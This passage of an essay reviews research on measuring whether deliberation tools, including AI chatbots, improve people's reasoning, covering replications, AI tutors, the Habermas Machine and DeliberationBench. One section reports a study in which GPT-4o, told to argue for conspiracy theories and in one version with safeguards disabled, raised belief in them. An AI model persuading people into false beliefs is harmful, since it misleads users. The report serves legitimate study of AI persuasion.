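In the next experiment, 47 participants explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their own positions, not counting people who failed an attention check. Explaining again lowered both participants' ratings of their own understanding and the extremity of their positions. Listing reasons had no overall effect on extremity and lowered rated understanding only slightly, a drop due mainly to people who couldn't think of a reason. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can base a reason on values, hearsay or a general principle without knowing much, whereas trying to describe the mechanism makes them face what they don't know.

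A third experiment measured behaviour. Ninety-two people either explained how a policy works or gave reasons for their position on it, then received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep, turn down or donate to a campaign group on either side. Nobody donated to the side they opposed. Among people with the strongest initial views, those who had given reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained how the policy works.

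These results appeal to designers of deliberation tools because they imply that a chatbot could make people both humbler and more moderate by asking "How would that work?" instead of "Why do you think so?" Fernbach and colleagues proposed that partisans discuss how policies work before they discuss their preferences, and Li and colleagues still cite the 2013 experiments as evidence that explaining how a policy works moderates extreme views.

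### Lower ratings, unchanged views

The evidence that explaining moderates people's views more than giving reasons does was weak from the start. The experiment that compared the two had 112 participants. The paper reports the difference in extremity as significant, but the published test statistic is 3.90, slightly below the roughly 3.93 needed with that sample size to meet the usual 5 per cent standard.

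*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports two preregistered replications of that experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the donation experiment, with 343. Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining how a policy works, but their positions were no less extreme, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. Only one of these effects passed a "small telescopes" analysis, which tests whether the original study was large enough to have had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the replication.

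Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the two failed replications. The original comparison implies that explaining reduced extremity by about 0.38 standard deviations more than giving reasons did (measured on the change in each person's score). If that is the true effect, an experiment with 306 people in two equal groups would detect it about 91 per cent of the time, and one with 405 people about 97 per cent of the time. The chance of both missing it is about 0.3 per cent. A much smaller effect could still exist, since small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects, but it would be of little use to anyone designing a tool.

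*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) tested 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found the opposite effect. Positions were more extreme when people articulated their understanding of a policy. The issues were more controversial than Fernbach's, and the city had recently been through serious political conflict, so the result may not apply to less divisive issues in calmer places, such as merit pay in Ohio. Still, it makes it hard to treat explanation as a safe way to moderate people's positions. Li's written exercise also left people with slightly more extreme positions than the irrelevant video did (d = 0.14), though it asked for their views and assumptions rather than a causal explanation.

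So far, the exercise has not been shown to reduce prejudice either. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, in *I Know That I Know Nothing*, tested whether lowering people's confidence in their understanding of policies would weaken the link between thinking that a group has a different worldview and being prejudiced against it. Their first preregistered experiment, with 296 people, did not support this idea.

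The remaining evidence for moderation is mostly correlational. In Fernbach's first experiment, people whose rated understanding fell furthest tended to hold less extreme positions afterwards, although the relationship was weak (r = −0.19). *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* reports that people who lowered their ratings of how well they understood the symptoms also tended to moderate their attitudes to self-restraint during the pandemic, whether they had started out strongly for restraint or strongly against it. But a person who ticks the ends of every scale the first time and answers more carefully the second will show both changes, even if neither causes the other.

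So the fall in rated understanding replicates, but the move to moderate views doesn't. This isn't very surprising. Someone who opposes a flat tax because they think the rich should pay a larger share of their income can admit to having no idea how it would affect investment and still oppose it just as strongly. Fernbach's own point that reasons can draw on values helps explain why his moderation effect might not appear.

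### Reading a rating that falls

Suppose a city convenes an assembly on congestion charging. Before it starts, a participant takes a 10-question test on how such charges work. She expects to get 8 right and gets 4. Two days later she expects to get 6 right, and does. She now rates her knowledge lower, although she knows more. Her calibration, the psychologists' term for the match between what she thinks she knows and what she does know, has gone from poor to perfect. An organiser who looked only at her self-ratings would miss this improvement and conclude that the assembly had confused her.

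A falling rating isn't a sign of success either, because an exercise that merely discouraged people would also lower their ratings. The experiments on zippers and snow suggest that some of the fall has little to do with the topic. If the participant in the example had first expected a score of 4 and got 4, then expected 2 and still got 4, her judgement of herself would have become less accurate. The rating is informative only alongside a test, preferably one where people predict their score before they take it.

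The fall in self-rated understanding can also last until an exit survey. In Li's experiment, the people who had written reflective answers still rated their understanding lower than the video group did after both groups had taken part in a group discussion (d = −0.21).

An organiser who can't fit in a test can still reduce the illusion before taking the first rating. If everyone first spends five minutes writing out how the policy is meant to work, the initial ratings will be more realistic, and a later rise or fall should be easier to interpret. Asking specifically about the mechanism should help for the same reason. These suggestions come from the laboratory research and would need a trial in a real deliberation.

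### When a chatbot does the explaining

So far the participants have produced the explanations. Many AI tools work the other way round and explain the issue to the participant.

*Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025) controlled for what the chatbot wrote. The experimenters had 102 university students answer four questions, such as "How do zippers work?", and used ChatGPT to prepare an explanation for each in advance. One group put its questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared explanations. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group read nothing. The students rated how well they could explain the answers, wrote an explanation, and then rated it.

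Ratings fell most in the ChatGPT group. On a seven-point scale, the drop was 0.54 points larger than among students who had read identical texts (p = 0.03) and 0.90 points larger than in the control group. Wording can't explain the difference between the ChatGPT group and the students who read the same texts. That difference could come from asking ChatGPT, from knowing that it wrote the answer, or both.

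The larger drop may be partly because the ChatGPT group wrote worse explanations, so it doesn't necessarily mean that these students started out more confident. Their explanations apparently were worse, since *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports that coders judged them less accurate than those of students who had simply read the texts. They were also shorter. Some of the extra drop may therefore have been honest self-criticism. This doesn't make exit surveys more trustworthy, because participants usually fill them in after reading the explanations but before trying to produce their own, which is when the ChatGPT group's ratings were least reliable.

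*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI might have this effect because people may count as their own knowledge whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. If so, the illusion should grow as access becomes easier. People may also pay less attention when using AI. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people working with AI were highly confident in their answers, whether right or wrong. Most had accepted the AI's output with little checking, often after pasting the question into the chat.

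### Four versions of a tutor

The chatbot's design seems to matter a good deal. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) randomly assigned 85 people, most of them students, to one of four versions of an AI tutor. The standard version gave a single full answer, as ordinary chatbots tend to. A second version answered and then asked users to explain what they had understood, which is close to Rozenblit and Keil's task. A third raised counterarguments and plausible wrong answers. The fourth guided users in small steps and showed the solution only if they pressed a button.

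Each participant had 6 to 8 minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers with a marking scheme fixed in advance, out of 3 for the concept and out of 4 for the puzzle.

People who used the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their average grade was 1.90 out of 3. People who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding at 4.32 and averaged 2.36. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard group rated itself at 91 and scored 63, while the explain-back group rated itself at 83 and scored 79. The conversion is crude, because a 5 for "I understand" may not mean the same as full marks, but it shows what the researchers mean by calling the explain-back group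 the best calibrated.

The standard group averaged only 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. The step-by-step group did best, scoring 1.14 standard deviations higher than the standard group (p = 0.002) without reporting a heavier workload. Its members rarely pressed the buttons for hints or solutions (the median was zero presses). The explain-back and counterargument groups also scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the standard group, but with about 21 people in each group, those differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

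The result about confidence is weaker than the one about learning. The contrast between 4.65 and 4.32 comes from the concept task, where grades did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.16). The paper also reports no separate test of the self-ratings. Its questionnaire results for understanding are almost identical to the results for the graded answers, apparently because they come from the same analysis. At one point the researchers compare the standard group's rating of 4.65 with its grade of 1.40, which makes the gap look large, but the rating is for the concept and the grade is for the puzzle.

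The standard chatbot also had disadvantages unrelated to explaining or hinting. The other three versions gave shorter answers and had buttons that produced summaries and quizzes, and quizzes are a well-established learning aid. Eleftheriou and colleagues also recruited partly through personal networks, which may have led all participants to give more generous ratings. The experiment is good evidence that people learn more from a step-by-step tutor than from a chatbot that hands over a complete answer. It is suggestive evidence that making people explain things back brings their confidence closer to their knowledge. Participants wrote only about one such explanation per task, and the feature would take almost no work to add to a chatbot that briefs the members of an assembly.

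### When the explanation is wrong

The explanations in these experiments were meant to be correct. A tool that briefs people on a current political issue will sometimes make errors, and the errors may not show up in participants' ratings.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) comes from research on explaining the decisions of AI systems, where researchers can test whether people understand a system by asking them to predict what it will do. The experimenters varied how often the explanations were correct. When they were always correct, 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When they were only 70 or 55 per cent correct, participants predicted the AI's decisions much less accurately, but 40 and 37 per cent, respectively, still agreed that they understood it.

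Participants' answers to the five survey questions correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with how well they predicted the AI's decisions (at most 0.24). Answers to Fulay's nine statements about learning also tended to correlate with each other. Ratings on the five questions did track accuracy when the explanations were fully correct and people were predicting well, but an organiser who already knew that both conditions held would have little need for the ratings.

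Researchers nevertheless continue to rely on them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explain an AI system's output, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. Trust rose more than twice as much among participants with at least a master's degree as among the others, while perceived understanding rose by broadly similar amounts in both groups. The gains in perceived understanding could reflect better comprehension of the charts or reassurance from a fluent paragraph. Asking participants to predict the system's next decision would help distinguish between these explanations.

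## Agreement and opinion change as signs of reasoning

Researchers who distrust participants' ratings of their own understanding can measure opinions instead. They ask the same policy question before and after a discussion, then report whether the group agreed more, whether people with extreme views became more moderate, or how many people changed their minds. These scores are easy to collect and work for political questions with no known right answer. They also suit organisers, since a council that convenes an assembly on housing usually wants a recommendation. Developers like them because they can train a model to write statements that people will endorse, whereas training one to improve people's reasoning would first require a way to score the reasoning.

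### Agreement without better reasoning

Opinions can converge through conformity. Someone who learns that the other four members of her group want a higher minimum wage may move towards their view because she dislikes being the only one who disagrees. She may also assume that four people are unlikely to be wrong, which is a kind of inference, but one she can make without hearing any arguments.

Averaging has a similar effect. Suppose three people think a congestion charge should be £2, £4 and £12. If each moves halfway towards the average of £6, they end up at £4, £5 and £9, and the gap between the highest and lowest figures falls from £10 to £5. Researchers who measured only the gap could not tell this apart from a discussion in which somebody explained how the charge would affect traffic.

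Persuasion can also produce moderation, whether or not the persuader's arguments are good. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with representative American samples, in which chatbots reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine and immigration policy. In the first experiment, the reduction was 20 percentage points and lasted a month. Argyle (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI and found that all four changed people's attitudes, but talking with the AI was not much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. If a one-way message changes opinions about as much as a conversation does, the change is poor evidence that people reasoned their way to it by exchanging arguments.

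A conversation can also improve without changing anyone's opinions. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested messages to one person in each online political conversation. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views. Neither person's policy positions changed, so a study that measured only opinion change would have missed these improvements.

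Finally, people may agree on a statement because it is vague enough for each of them to read their own view into it. This risk is greatest with tools, such as the Habermas Machine, that search for wording a group will accept.

### How the Habermas Machine finds its wording

The procedure that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used for each question takes about 15 minutes:

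1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
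4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner, and the system uses the critiques to produce revised statements.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

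The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidates in pairs. If one candidate beats each of the others, it wins. Suppose a group ranks three statements about the voting age. One favours lowering it, one favours keeping it, and the third is the cautious "Young people deserve more of a say, and any change needs care".

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
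| Two firm supporters | Lower it | Cautious | Keep it |
| One lukewarm supporter | Cautious | Lower it | Keep it |
| Two opponents | Keep it | Cautious | Lower it |

The cautious statement beats "lower it" by three votes to two because the opponents prefer it, and it beats "keep it" by the same margin because the supporters prefer it. It wins even though only one person ranked it first. This is a sensible way to choose a text that a divided group can accept, but nobody in the example has learned anything or reconsidered a reason.

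The machine's statements needn't be empty. In the 2024 experiments, outside raters judged them clearer and more informative than statements written by human mediators. However, Tessler and colleagues warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the same method could produce short, bland statements in much larger groups.

### The 2024 experiments

Tessler, Bakker and their co-authors tested the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They collected the data in 2023 using Chinchilla, a language model much weaker than current ones, so the results are better evidence about the procedure than about what AI can now do.

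In one experiment, the researchers randomly chose one member of each group to act as mediator and offered a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators had some instructions but were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

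Tessler and colleagues also measured how far each group agreed on the underlying question. Their index is the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60, so one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points. Across the three main sets of groups, the index rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one net switch in every five groups, or one person in 25. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

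A further 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and agreement in their groups did not change. The researchers conclude that mediation does more than expose people to other views. But the result is also evidence against the idea that the machine's users convinced each other, because people who read their fellow members' reasons first-hand did not converge. The machine may have presented those reasons better, or its statements may only have shown people where the group stood. Only the machine's users wrote critiques, but that probably didn't matter. In an exploratory analysis of an experiment without critiques, groups that preferred a human mediator's statement converged to a similar degree.

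Where groups disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers tested one version of the conformity explanation by checking whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no such relationship (p = 0.37). However, participants may need only one statement to work out what most of the group thinks.

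In a survey after each round, participants also reported moving closer to the group in 30.1 per cent of rounds and not changing their view in 60.3 per cent. Yet in 66.6 per cent of rounds they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people reported no change of view but still preferred the group's wording to their own. The machine may have expressed their view better than they had, or the statement may have been broad enough to include it.

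In the 2026 follow-up, participants "frequently" reported learning more about the issue and about other viewpoints, but self-reported learning often matches test results poorly. They also almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is weak evidence against conformity, since people who go along with a group don't always notice that they are doing so.

### What the researchers did not measure

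The published outcomes are positions, rankings, ratings of statements and survey answers. They don't include a test of what participants knew, a measure of whether their opinions became more consistent, or a decision with a correct answer. Participants did rate the quality of the argument in the machine's statement, but a group can endorse a well-argued text without any member having become better at arguing.

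The machine also has no way to check facts. If all five members overestimate the cost of free childcare tenfold, they may agree on a clear statement opposing it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that ill-informed opinions could lead to an ill-informed statement, and in 2026 they wrote that the original design had deliberately set aside the substance of people's opinions. They now suggest that an AI could help participants learn about the topic and test their assumptions before the group meets. They tried the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly, but left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that real assemblies usually include.

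Critics have mostly objected to agreement as a goal. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the design overemphasises agreement and reduces people to producing and evaluating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's related objection that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, doesn't hold that deliberation should aim at consensus. The designers can fairly reply that a group statement can record a disagreement as well as a shared view, and that people who want to act together have to agree on something.

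Henrik Skaug Sætra's criticism of the measurements is harder to answer. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, he points out that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to understand or respect the people they disagreed with, and says that the machine may create only an "illusion of consensus". The survey answers about learning other viewpoints are relevant here, but they are self-reports. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science* that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how much its results depend on design choices, such as the voting rule. If so, some of the endorsement came from a belief that the machine was objective rather than from the content of its statements.

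### Moderation through Socratic questions

The Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* comes closer to separating changed opinions from improved reasoning. It reports two preregistered experiments, with 5,000 participants, on a chatbot that asks people to explain the arguments for their own position.

Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered what appears to be the same project and describes the conditions in detail. The Socratic chatbot asks open questions about a person's argument without giving opinions. The comparison conditions were writing a short paragraph without AI, talking to a chatbot about feelings on the issue, having a chatbot correct grammar, and waiting for two minutes. These comparisons are well chosen because grammar correction controls for the novelty of using an AI, and the written paragraph controls for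 the effect of stopping to think. Both controls matter here because people who start at the end of a scale can move only towards the middle.

The first experiment was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than the written paragraph, the conversation about feelings or the grammar correction did. The second compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. Participants with extreme positions again moderated them, most on abortion, where supporters of the two parties had initially agreed most. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Their views on issues they hadn't discussed barely changed, and the effects had only partly persisted after a month.

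This is much better evidence about whether people's views become more moderate than Fernbach's experiments, which had far fewer participants. It also seems to conflict with his explanation, since he found that asking people for reasons did not change how extreme their views were. Perhaps follow-up questions account for the different result.

The project's two main outcomes were the thoughtfulness of people's arguments and movement away from extreme positions. An analysis of the conversations suggests that people moderated because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. Considering other perspectives is arguably better reasoning in itself, and Mercier and Landemore would probably agree. But someone who saw only the change in positions could easily have assumed that the arguments had improved too.

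Moderation was also concentrated among people who started with little confidence in their view, who readily followed cues from political elites, or who had little contact with the other party. The first two characteristics suggest that some participants were easily led, perhaps by an opinion they thought they could detect behind the chatbot's questions. The third fits a more flattering explanation, because people who seldom meet the other side have more to gain from imagining its arguments. (The registration also lists a short reflection test, which is a more direct measure of thinking than a change of position.)

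### Matching the direction of a deliberative poll

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tried to make opinion change more informative by testing whether it went in the same direction as in a deliberative poll. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects from tax reform and voting rules to how human-like chatbots should be. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model for an average of about 10 minutes. The rest formed a control group and talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

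About 44 per cent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift in these participants' ratings with the average shift in the original poll. The two shifts were positively associated, both for proposals on American policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group had no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26). That is reassuring, but the control group had only about 85 people per topic, a third as many as the discussion group, so an association would have been harder to detect.

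Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models' influence is broadly good for people's beliefs, but this inference is shaky. A chatbot that only told users how the deliberative poll on their topic came out would do very well on the benchmark. Some users would go along with the result without considering any reasons, and average opinions would shift in the same direction as the poll's. The three researchers concede a version of this point in a later blog post, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, writing that models could move users in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side.

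A shift in the average can also hide different individual changes. Suppose half of a group rates a proposal 8 and the other half rates it 2. In a deliberative poll, the opponents hear something that impresses them and move from 2 to 3. If they instead talk to a chatbot, the supporters move from 8 to 9 because it encourages them. Average support rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but the gap between the two sides narrows from 6 points to 5 in the poll and widens to 7 with the chatbot.

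After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation of people's ratings on the American policy questions rose by 0.11, while in the deliberative polls it had fallen by 0.13. The rise with the chatbots was statistically significant on its own, but not in comparison with the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed with the chatbots (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that people may have heard more of what they wanted to hear from the models than they would have from human opponents, though they did not test this.

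The benchmark also relies on the assumption that people in deliberative polls change their minds mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion. This is plausible, and participants often score higher on knowledge tests afterwards. But they also spend a weekend with neighbours and moderators whose approval they may want. Even a perfect match would show only that the chatbot influenced people much as the poll did, including through any pressure to conform.

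The benchmark is more useful as a warning. If people who talked to a new model consistently shifted their opinions in the opposite direction from people who had deliberated, someone should investigate why. The researchers recommend roughly this use and advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark.

The six models changed participants' opinions in much the same way, but participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 significantly lower than the others on most of these qualities. An exit survey asking for such ratings would have been a poor way to tell which model had influenced participants most.

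### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

On most political questions, researchers can't tell whether someone changed their mind for the better. Conspiracy theories are an exception, because many of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with a language model that offered counterevidence reduced belief in such theories, and that the effect lasted. This challenged the common view that people believe them out of psychological need and that facts are therefore useless. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later tested the approach on antisemitic conspiracy theories, with 1,224 Americans who endorsed one. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues extended it to theories that are still developing.

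These results do not prove that conversation with an AI makes people more rational, because an AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In three preregistered experiments, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version with its safeguards disabled raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. The standard version had very similar effects, so its safeguards did little to stop it from raising belief.

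People in both conditions talked to the same model about the same kind of theory, and both groups changed their minds. No one could have told from the size of the change alone which group had ended up better informed. Similarly, an organiser who reports that 40 per cent of participants changed their views after using a tool cannot tell from that figure whether they ended up better informed.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a corrective conversation reversed the false beliefs it had induced. In a revised version of the paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they add that arguing against the theories produced more large changes in belief than arguing for them, and that a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. These findings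 are encouraging, but most concern the information the tool supplies, and they show less about how well people can tell good information from bad.

### When a change of mind is good evidence

Opinion change is still worth measuring. Someone whose opinion would stay the same whatever she heard isn't basing it on the arguments, and a discussion in which nobody changes their mind gives little sign that people are listening.

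There is also some evidence that people respond to what an AI tells them and don't merely defer to it because they consider it objective. Costello told Nautilus that the debunking conversations worked just as well when participants thought they were talking to another person. They also worked when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds. However, people might respond to false claims in the same way.

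The virtual citizens' assembly provides a different kind of support. Its 200 members, working in separate small groups, considered the same nine questions. Agreement that the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and agreement with encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 per cent. Fewer than half initially agreed with either proposal, so conformity to the existing majority is a less likely explanation for these shifts than it is for the rise in support for reducing the prison population, from 60 to 75 per cent. Tessler and colleagues found no significant sign that a slant in the machine's statements explained the shifts. Something in the content may have convinced people, although this analysis was exploratory and the assembly had no control group.

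How strongly a change of mind indicates good reasoning depends on how often people also change their minds for bad reasons. Suppose that 30 per cent of people change their view after a sound argument and 30 per cent do so after a misleading one. If equal numbers hear each kind, half of those who change have heard the misleading argument, so the change is no evidence of which one they heard. If only 10 per cent change their view after the misleading argument, three-quarters of those who change have heard the sound one (30 out of every 40), so a change of view is reasonable evidence of having heard it.

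To estimate these percentages for a deliberation tool, researchers could have independent experts rate arguments for the same proposal as strong or weak, then randomly assign groups to receive one kind or the other. If the tool improves reasoning, its users should become more responsive to the strong arguments than to the weak ones. A tool that makes people equally responsive to both would change many minds, and perhaps produce much agreement, without improving their reasoning.

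## Tests of knowledge before and after deliberation

A factual quiz avoids the main weakness of opinion change as a measure, because the researcher knows which answers are right. If more people can say after a weekend of discussion what a fuel tax consists of, they have learned something, whatever they now think of the tax. Knowing more isn't the same as reasoning better. But someone who reasons carefully from false facts will often end up in the wrong place, and much of the case for deliberation rests on the idea that people change their minds because they learn. (DeliberationBench relied on it, for example.)

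### How the tests work

Organisers of deliberative polls usually put the same factual questions in the surveys before and after the event. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024) describe a typical set in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*. In November 2023 they brought together 671 Finns as a Citizens' Parliament on drug policy and fuel taxes, and asked them eight questions with four possible answers each. Two of the questions were how many people in Finland inject drugs (about 25,000) and which three charges make up the excise duty on fuel.

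Subtracting a control group's gain removes what people would have learned from the news anyway. It only partly removes the effect of curiosity, because someone about to spend a weekend discussing fuel taxes has more reason to look up an answer than someone who has only agreed to fill in another questionnaire.

Allowing for guesses as well takes some arithmetic. Suppose a question has four options, and 40 per cent of each group answer it correctly before the event. Afterwards, 64 per cent of the participants and 46 per cent of the control group do. The participants gain 24 points and the control group 6, so the raw effect, before allowing for guesses, is 18 points.

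But some of the right answers were lucky. If a share *k* of people know the answer and the rest pick one of the four options at random, the share who get it right is

p = k + (1 − k) / 4, which gives k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75.

| | Right before | Know before | Right after | Know after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40% | 20% | 64% | 52% |
| Control group | 40% | 20% | 46% | 28% |

After correcting for guessing, participants' knowledge rose by 32 points and the control group's by 8, so the effect is 24 points. This is larger than the uncorrected effect because some of the people who learned an answer had already guessed it correctly before deliberation, so the raw scores don't reflect what they learned.

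Guessing can also make it look as if participants learned something when they didn't, if the survey lets them skip a question or answer "don't know". Suppose 20 out of 100 participants know the answer to a question with four options, and the other 80 admit that they don't. After deliberating, they have learned nothing about this question but feel better informed, so the 80 all guess. About 20 of them will be right, which doubles the score from 20 to 40 per cent. Subtracting the control group's gain won't remove this error, because nothing has made its members more willing to guess.

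### Voters who read a panel's statement

Some of the largest experiments on knowledge and mini-publics tested people who had not deliberated. Oregon set up the Citizens' Initiative Review in 2009 to counter misinformation about ballot measures. A panel of 20 to 24 residents, chosen roughly at random, spends four or five days hearing supporters, opponents and neutral experts, then writes a one-page guide to the measure. The state prints the guide in its official voters' pamphlet.

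*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 experiments on these statements from five states, with 10,872 registered voters who had not yet voted. The experimenters randomly chose who read the panel's statement, and the others saw either nothing or the official voter guide. Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true or false and said how sure they were.

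Under this scoring, a confident right answer gets 2 points, an unsure right answer 1, "don't know" 0, an unsure wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2. Someone who guesses at random on a true-or-false question is as likely to lose points as to gain them, so on average guessing scores no higher than answering "don't know". The scale also penalises people who are sure of something false, whereas an ordinary quiz gives them the same score as people who have no idea.

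People who read the statement scored higher, but some groups gained more than others. Among white respondents, the share who were confidently right was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers, compared with about 7 points among Hispanic respondents. Black and Asian respondents also gained significantly less than white respondents, and people with middle incomes gained slightly more than poorer or richer people. Ársælsson and Gastil describe these differences as relatively small. They are small in absolute terms, but the gap of about 3 points between white and Hispanic respondents is nearly a third of the gain among white respondents.

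Men and women gained about equally, as did younger and older people, people with and without a degree, and people who follow politics closely or hardly at all. On this measure, deliberation didn't favour educated and politically engaged people, a long-standing worry among its critics.

Ársælsson and Gastil checked two explanations for the ethnic gap. Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents had slightly less faith in deliberation, but controlling for this did not narrow the gap. The groups also did not differ in what they knew beforehand. The researchers speculate that a small panel in a state that is 74 per cent white can include only one or two members of any minority, and that the wording of the panel's statement may reflect this. Women make up about half of each panel and learned as much as men, which is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

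When organisers test an AI system that briefs people or summarises a discussion, it would help to report knowledge gains by group too, since an average could hide a similar gap.

These voters read one page and answered questions about its claims, presumably within minutes. Their gains show that people learn something from careful written information even if they never discuss it.

### Reading, thinking and talking

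Most participants in a deliberative poll get information in several ways. In a Finnish poll, participants received a briefing pack a week ahead, watched a video that summarised it, heard nine experts in three hearings and talked in groups of about ten. If their scores rise, the pack alone may have caused the increase.

Separating these influences requires more than one comparison group. The figures below are invented, but they show how the subtraction would work.

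| What people get | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | 40% | 42% |
| Briefing pack | 40% | 58% |
| Briefing pack and time to think it through alone | 40% | 61% |
| Briefing pack and a group discussion | 40% | 63% |

The organiser could truthfully announce that people who joined the discussion gained 23 points, which is 21 more than people who only took the surveys. Of those 21 points, 16 come from reading, another 3 could have come from thinking alone, and 2 come from talking to other people.

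*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (American Journal of Political Science, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned constituents of two US senators to deliberate in an online group, deliberate individually, or only receive information. According to the paper, there had been little evidence on what public deliberation adds to individual deliberation. The question matters more now because a chatbot that questions people one at a time is a cheap way to provide individual deliberation. If it taught people as much as a group discussion did, the case for convening groups would have to rest on benefits other than knowledge.

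Mercier and Landemore found that people who only read change their attitudes less than people who also talk, but this doesn't show whether those who only read also learn less. A person can learn every fact in a briefing pack and keep the same attitude, or change their attitude without learning any of the facts.

The effect of information on knowledge also depends on who wrote it. *Mini-Public's Statements and Media as Transmitters of Deliberative Judgments* (Leino, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) reports a field experiment around a Finnish citizens' jury on forest policy. According to the University of Turku's *Citizens' Jury Statement Increased Readers' Knowledge of the Issue*, people who read the jury's statement learned from it, while reading a news story generally did not increase knowledge and even reinforced some false beliefs. A discussion tool would appear to increase knowledge much more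 when compared with that news story than with the jury's statement.

### Is it just recall?

Sceptics object that these quizzes test whether people remember what the organisers have just told them. For example, a participant who reads on Monday that about 25,000 Finns inject drugs could tick "25,000" on Sunday from memory alone.

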